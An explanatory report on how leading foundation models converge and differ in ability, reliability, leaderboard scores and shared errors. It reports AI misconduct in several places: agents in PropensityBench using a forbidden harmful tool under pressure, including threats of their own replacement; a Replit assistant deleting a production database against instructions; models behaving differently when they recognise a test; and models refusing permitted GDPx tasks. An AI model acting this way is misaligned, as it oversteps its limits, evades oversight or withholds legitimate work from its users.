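# Sources of differentiation among converging foundation models

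## What foundation models have in common and how they can differ

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a large group of researchers at Stanford University, chose the word "foundation" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other things. Several companies now make models with similar scores. In March 2026 the top four were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard of human votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report suggested that cost, speed, reliability and suitability for a particular field may now matter more to users.

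### From training data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides building an AI product into six stages. Developers first collect data, mostly from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. Next, in pre-training, the model predicts a missing piece of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) whenever the prediction is wrong. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so developers can use an enormous amount of it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

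Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, such as working code. They may also train it on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. They test the model between rounds and stop when it meets their specification. Two models with nearly the same pre-training can end up behaving differently after this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

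The public uses a larger system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers can add safeguards at this stage, meaning filters, refusals and access rules. Someone then hosts the result. The developer may keep the weights private and sell access through its own service, or release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. After release, developers monitor how people use the product and update it.

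Different organisations can carry out different stages. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable if the company that builds on it takes precautions. People who compare two models are therefore often comparing two whole products. Stanford HAI observed that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, so an outsider can seldom tell which stage produced the difference.

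### The 2021 warning about homogenization

By 2021 nearly every leading language-processing system was adapted from one of a few models, such as Google's BERT. Bommasani and colleagues called this homogenization. An improvement to BERT could benefit the whole field at once, but every product built on a shared model also inherits its defects. The researchers thought this danger was worse because a foundation model's abilities and defects emerge from training instead of being written in by developers, which makes the defects hard to find before others have built on the model.

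A follow-up, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), found signs that systems with shared training data concentrate their bad outcomes on the same people. But the original warning was about many products built on one model. The leading models of 2026 come from separate companies that train their own, so a defect in one could spread to the others only through overlapping data, copied methods or distillation.

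### Ability, reliability and conduct

Ability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) measure ability, usually as the share of tasks the model gets right.

Reliability is how dependably the model does what it can do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and turned it into twelve measures for AI agents, which are models equipped with tools to carry out tasks. One of the measures shows why an average score is not enough. Run every task several times, write p for the share of runs that succeed on a given task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose agent A always completes the same half of its tasks and never the other half. Each p is 1 or 0, and A scores 1. Agent B completes every task on half of its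 attempts, so each p is 0.5 and B scores 0. Both are right 50% of the time. A's owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it, and B's owner cannot. (An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the figure is of no use without the accuracy beside it.)

Reliability also covers how consistently a model performs when someone rewords a request or a tool breaks, how severe its failures are, and whether its confidence predicts its success. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the wrong answers. Discrimination is the separate property of having confidence levels that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

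Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and again with reworded instructions and with deliberate faults in the tools. Over those two years, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The three companies' models were similar in overall reliability, but sensitivity to rewording varied substantially from model to model. The study used two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and other software could give different profiles.

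Conduct is what a model tends to do when it could do several things, and researchers usually call such tendencies propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best. Any leading model can calculate this, but a very cautious one may still take the certain 10 dollars, and a reckless one may try for the 500.

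Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a tendency differently from an ability. A standard model of test-taking puts the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a tendency, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u goes to infinity, too much of the tendency never hurts, and the formula reduces to the one for ability. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on deliberately easy questions, and found that ability and tendency together predicted results better than either did alone. Because they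 induced the tendencies, the experiment is better evidence about the measuring method than about how far models differ when left alone.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested more dangerous conduct. Each simulated agent received a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The permitted tool then returned errors every time, while increasingly urgent messages warned of deadlines, lost revenue or the agent's own replacement. The score was the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its description and the warning unchanged. General ability was largely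 unrelated to the scores. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and an agent that behaved well could never finish its task, so the percentages don't measure rates of harm in ordinary use. Even so, leading models of the same year behaved very differently in the same situation.

The line between reliability and conduct is partly conventional. The European Union's code of practice for general AI models also separates capabilities from propensities, but it lists lack of reliability as a propensity, alongside misalignment with human intent and discriminatory bias, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP. Separating reliability from conduct is useful because the remedies differ. Making a model more consistent helps if it fails at random, but not if it consistently does the wrong thing.

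### Why rivals catch up, and what could stop them

Models can be expected to converge in ability for several reasons. Nearly all the leading ones use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from data from the same internet on similar kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes how ideas spread between laboratories as researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct rivals' methods from public hints. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Part of the effect may be psychological, since a laboratory will put more effort into something it knows can be done.

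Distillation is even faster, and it doesn't require the leader's consent. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, sees a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, then others work out how it did so and catch up. It says the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation.

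Computing power is the main thing that could break the cycle. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on it than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because the rich laboratories copy too, and partly because using a borrowed idea still requires a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader also advances. It guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces such a gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The gap could widen if export controls restrict access to chips, or if leading companies keep their best models to themselves or use them to speed up their own research. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

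Catching up on a benchmark is also easier than catching up in general, so models with equal scores can still differ in ability. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. OpenAI's small "mini" models, for example, often fall behind on tasks that need a lot of remembered knowledge.

### Four sources of difference

The earliest source of differentiation is training, which includes the broad data, the post-training examples and any outputs taken from other models. If two assistants are otherwise equally able, the one whose developer added years of appliance-repair conversations will probably be better at working out why a dishwasher won't drain.

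Which defects developers find in time to fix depends on what they test. For example, a developer building a help desk for a telephone company who only tries "cancel my subscription" may release a product that can't handle "end my plan". A competitor who tried both wordings would have caught the problem.

Deployment limits, meaning safeguards and hosting, can make the same model behave differently in different products. A homework app for children might block a question about drug doses that the same model would answer in a service for nurses.

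Failure cost is how much loss a wrong output causes and who bears it. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, while a wrong refund takes money from a shop or its customer. Failure cost depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself, and it determines how much reliability is enough. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Two agents with equal failure rates can therefore expose their owners to very different losses.

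### How anyone knows that a model has failed

A model has failed when it does not do what its developer or user intended and the result is wrong or harmful. To detect a failure, someone needs the output and a standard to judge it by, preferably before the damage is done. Sometimes the failure is obvious, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. It was harder to detect when a New York City government chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, because anyone who did not already know the law could not tell from the advice that it was wrong.

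The easiest way to identify a model's likely errors is to use its own confidence. If its confidence drops when it is about to be wrong, a user can check the low-confidence answers and accept the others. This requires discrimination as well as calibration, and Rabanser and colleagues' results were least encouraging on discrimination.

A second model can also review the first one's answer, and disagreement is a reason to look closer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if both models learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, so the concern raised in 2021 applies here too.

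Tests before release have the advantage of an answer key, but the key can be wrong. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' calibration scores, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. A more serious problem is that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the news agency AAP's copy of the report's announcement.

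The remaining place to look is in records of use, meaning logs, complaints and incident reports. They concern real failures that did harm, but they come late, and only if someone keeps them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, calls on providers to start documenting before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident. They would have little time to reconstruct it, since according to BCLP a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

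## How close the leading models are

The usual evidence for convergence is the ranking on Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, a spread of 22 points. A year earlier the top four had been about 97 points apart, according to Stanford HAI. The leading models are further apart on several other rankings from 2026, mostly because those rankings use harder questions or questions that developers have not seen.

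### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*. A model usually needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. By 22 November 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

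Arena calculates all the scores together from these votes. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which is a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on d, the difference between their scores:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the votes to estimate a margin of error.

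Two models with equal scores each win half the time. In March, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by 22 points, so a voter would have preferred it about 53% of the time. The 97-point lead of the year before corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in early 2023 corresponds to 76%. By this measure, the leading models have converged substantially over three years.

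In March the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 49 points, which means a predicted win rate of 57%. That rate was 73% in May 2023 and 51% in August 2024, so open-weight models nearly caught up and then fell back. Stanford HAI also expresses some gaps as percentages of the score, such as 3.4% for the March lead. These percentages have no useful meaning, because the formula for win rates uses only the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction.

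Two models can differ substantially in ability and still have a win rate near 50% against each other, because many requests are too easy to reveal the difference. Suppose model A always wins on the hardest 10% of requests, and voters can't tell the models apart on the other 90%. A wins all of the first group and half of the second, so its overall win rate is 55%, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

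Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about opinions on Twitter in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think that most people praising or dismissing new models there don't work on problems hard enough to test them, and that their opinions mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to use, which matters to buyers but is different from ability.

Developers can also tailor a model to Arena's voters. According to Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that companies can test several variants privately, which makes the published comparisons less reliable. They also showed that training on more Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb the ranking, which Meta disputed. If every leading company optimises for the same voters, their scores may converge without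 their models becoming equally good at other things.

### The Intelligence Index and its revision

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into a single score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026 it replaced much of the index with harder material. The fifth version has nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and each area counts for a quarter of the score. One new test, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks from real software projects and measures whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Another has 70 scientific research tasks that the model carries out by typing commands.

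Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or held-out answers. The share had been 40% since September and 20% before that. Artificial Analysis said it raised the share to prevent "gaming" by developers.

On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, it was 12 points behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46. But Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. The best models available for download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

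Private questions explain only part of the wider gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on the research tasks (34%, against 63% for the leader) and on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions (37% against 68%). Neither seems to be part of the private 60%. Artificial Analysis describes four other tests, with 55% of the weight, as private or held-out, and each of these two has too much weight to be the remaining 5%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test in the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model. The difficulty and subject of the questions therefore also matter.

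Removing easy questions from a benchmark widens the gap between models' scores, even though their answers stay the same. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts and kept the other 40. Suppose one model solves 60 of the original 70 and another solves 50, a gap of 14 percentage points. If both solved all 30 of the dropped questions, they now have 30 and 20 right out of 40, a gap of 25 points.

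A point on one version of the index is not worth the same as a point on another, so it would be wrong to say that open-weight models lost 9 points of ground in October. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the version in use at the start of September, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the fifth version. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. The revision does show that the 3-point gap depended heavily on the choice of tests.

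### How a test can hide a gap

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. The S-shaped curve for test-taking, σ(θ − b), where θ is a model's ability and b is the difficulty of the questions, shows how this happens. If two models' abilities differ by 1 and the difficulty is halfway between them, they score 62% and 38%. If the questions are so easy that the models are 5 and 4 units above b, they score 99.3% and 98.2%. The difference in ability is the same, but a reader of the second pair of scores would probably call the models equal.

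Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September 2026 because the test had saturated.

The gap is also small at the other end of the curve. On a test that is far too hard, the two models would score 1.8% and 0.7%, again about one point apart. But the better model would succeed more than twice as often, so when scores are very low, their ratio can be more informative than their difference.

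The measured gap between models also depends on the scoring rule. If one model meets each of a job's 20 requirements 99% of the time and another does so 97% of the time, their scores differ by 2 points when each requirement is marked separately. When a job counts only if all 20 requirements are met, the models score 82% and 54%, assuming their errors are independent.

Stanford HAI reported that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on benchmarks in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is a more demanding test of 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which an attempt must reach 95% on the grading criteria to pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, Meta's Muse Wonder 6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. These models are newer than the ones Stanford HAI compared, and with only 50 assignments their exact order may not be reliable,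 but Sonnet 5.5 passed more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Contamination is a different problem: if a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may repeat answers it has already seen. A developer can also train a model on the kinds of question that popular tests contain without copying any of them. Both practices raise a model's score on public tests more than they raise its ability. If trailing developers do more of this, the gap in public test scores will shrink even if the gap in ability does not.

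In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model did about as well as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's own selection of tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The gap between the two models varied widely from test to test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both scored 96% on one of the mathematics competitions. DeepSeek was far behind on two tests that were not public, scoring 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 78% on translating programs between programming languages. Across all the tests, CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

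CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to suit the result. The comparison still doesn't prove contamination, because DeepSeek may have reported only the tests on which its model did best. The model also did badly (an estimated 32% against 71%) on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform, which suggests that it was weaker in some subjects whether or not the questions were secret.

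Faulty questions make close scores harder to interpret. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. Once several models are near that limit, most of the remaining difference in their scores comes from how they happen to answer the faulty questions. Flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, according to Stanford University (2025).

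It is less clear how common such faults are. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K. But its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If the chart uses the term that way, the rates for the full tests are probably much lower.

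### The gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, so it can keep measuring progress after any one of them saturates. Not every model has been run on every benchmark, so Epoch AI links the benchmarks through the models they have in common. For example, if model A has been run on an old benchmark and a new one, its results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then place model B, which has been run only on the new benchmark, on the same scale as models run only on the old one.

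A model's expected score on each test follows the S-shaped curve used to model test-taking, and a model gains most by doing well on difficult tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 on the scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points can be converted to time. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The spread was about 4 points, or less than four months of progress, and the margins of error overlapped. The large American companies were close on this measure as well as on Arena.

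Open-weight models were further behind than the four-month average lag suggests. To calculate that average, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as caught up if that model came out ahead in just 5% of recalculations on resampled data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

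Epoch AI says its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may still be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models. The lag is not shrinking, since Epoch AI earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Chinese models lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. No Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of that period, according to Epoch AI.

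Yet Stanford HAI, which relied on Arena, concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, equivalent to a win rate of 56%. The Arena gap can be this small even if the models are half a year apart on difficult problems, because a voter with an everyday request may hardly notice the difference. CAISI's estimate of eight months, from a different set of tests, is close to Epoch AI's.

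Models with the same overall ECI can also have different strengths. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software using only the tests in each field, while keeping its estimates of how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models in most generations have done better in software than their general scores predict, and that they have done worse in mathematics. The difference in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general scores.

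### The standings in November 2026

In the last week of November, Google had the top three places in Arena's text ranking, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A week earlier, the first and tenth models were 26 points apart, so the leader would have won about 54% of votes against the tenth. The leader's score had a margin of error of 10 points either way. The best Chinese model was in 22nd place but would have won about 44% of votes against the leader.

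IT之家 also published Arena's rankings for web development and agents in the week to 22 November, where the gaps were wider. In web development, Anthropic's best model would have won about 58% of votes against the best model from either Google or OpenAI. The agent ranking uses a percentage called net improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, while Google's best model had 18.3% and OpenAI's had 13.9%.

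Artificial Analysis ranks OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra did especially well in science but no better than its predecessor on the firm's separate index for coding agents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points behind Astra on the Intelligence Index. Such small differences deserve little trust, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

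GDPx, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched on 1 November, is much harder. It has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and materials science, where its makers expect the most capable models to be most valuable. The best model at launch scored 12%. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November.

| Ranking | Anthropic's best | Google's best | OpenAI's best |
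|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 1,507 | 1,527 | outside the top ten |
| Arena, web development | 1,824 | 1,769 | 1,766 |
| Arena, agents | 27.4% | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| Intelligence Index | first place | about 60 | 62 |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 10.9% | 19.3% |

Each company does best on at least one of these measures. Google is first when people vote on ordinary conversations but well behind on GDPx, and the reverse is true of OpenAI. OpenAI's 2.9-point lead over Anthropic on GDPx amounts to only about six tasks, so it could easily change. Google is further behind, by more than 8 points, and OpenAI's best model scores nearly twice as high as Google's.

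Safeguards distort the GDPx scores somewhat, because some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI was first in that one too. The researchers also suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology because its competitors refused more of the tasks.

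Models now hold first place for much less time than they used to. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. On Arena's text ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September 2026 and lost it four days later to Gemini 4 Argon, which Gemini 4 Carbon replaced at the end of October, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026).

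The case for convergence is therefore strong for everyday conversation, older public exams, and the overall ability of the largest American companies' models. It is weak for long or difficult professional tasks, where the best models still fail most of the time and some fail far more often than others. It is also weak for open-weight and Chinese models, which look close to the leaders in votes and on the tests their developers report, but are roughly half a year or more behind on broader sets of tests. Models with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Of the nine tests in the October version of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in three, and five other models shared first place across the other six.

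## Whether similar models make the same mistakes

Two models that each get 90% of a test right may miss the same questions or different ones. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of the questions, and a user who compares their answers will notice most mistakes. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing them reveals none of the mistakes. Real pairs of models fall in between. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

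### Shared wrong answers in 350 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. The first, from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison.

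Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree 13% of the time.

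The average pair agreed 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than the chance rate. Some pairs gave nearly identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. The résumé task had no fixed options, so the researchers measured each model's error by subtracting the human rating from the model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

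Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its agreement when the others are equal. On HELM, models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often, while models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, less than a shared company (7 points) or a shared base architecture (8 points). But the effect grows as accuracy rises, and two models that were both two standard deviations above average would agree about 15 points more often. This is the study's most worrying result because it suggests that rival companies' models become harder to tell apart by their errors as they improve.

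### CAPA, a measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA uses the probability that a model assigns to every option, not just the option it chooses. A model that gives option A 99% and one that gives it 51% choose the same answer, but they are much less alike than two models that both give it 99%.

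To calculate CAPA, a researcher first finds how often the models would agree if each picked its answers according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over all the options, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to an option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance is

chance = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × r

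where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, and r is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). CAPA is then

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models each get 70% of a four-option test right and are always certain of their answers. By chance, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓), or 52% in total. If they actually give the same answer on 76% of the questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5, which means they reach half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

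Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, it rose in all 14 subjects. It rose more steeply for models given extra training to follow instructions. The values were often modest. For example, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions and 0.04 for the versions without that training.

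The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so they predate GPT-5 and every model in the 2026 rankings.

### Effects on model judges and hiring

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human markers are slow and expensive. Shared mistakes distort the marks. Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a researcher marks other models against its answers. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, it chooses the judge's wrong answer 12 times, so it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model is marked down whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

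Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using real answer keys to correct the scores for each combination of judge and model.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models acted as judges, deciding without an answer key whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, also made by Alibaba, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even when those models came from other companies. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending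 on the judge. Excluding models made by the judge's own company from a ranking therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same model and job description, they would interview the same people and the other 75% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interviews, far fewer than with a shared model but far more than if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

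When each firm could hire only one person, however, using one model everywhere was best for the applicants who were hired, because the favourites had many offers to choose from. It also reduced the advantage of applying widely. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. But a single randomly chosen model was the worst of the model-based options for the firms, which missed more of the best candidates. The firms did best with the latest model from each company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

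Firms can share a hiring system without relying on a single model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) simulated this and found that firms did best when they all used the same combination of many algorithms, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all used a single one. The combination does well because it pools independent estimates of each candidate. The benefit would probably be smaller with language models, because their errors on résumés are strongly correlated.

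### Whether the questions explain the agreement

Both 2025 measures assume that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Neither baseline accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and one of them, Nikhil Garg, later tested its effect with Jo and Raghavan. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), they concluded that accounting for difficulty can remove most of the apparent excess agreement.

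Differences in question difficulty can make unrelated models look alike. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each have a 90% chance of getting an easy one right and a 30% chance of getting a hard one right. Their errors are independent within each half. Each model gets 60% right overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that they will be right together or wrong together on 52% of the questions. The actual figure is 70%, because both usually succeed on the easy half and usually fail on the hard half.

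A tempting wrong answer has a similar effect on the measure that Kim and colleagues used. On a four-option question, three quarters of the models that answer incorrectly might choose the same wrong option, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong would then agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average.

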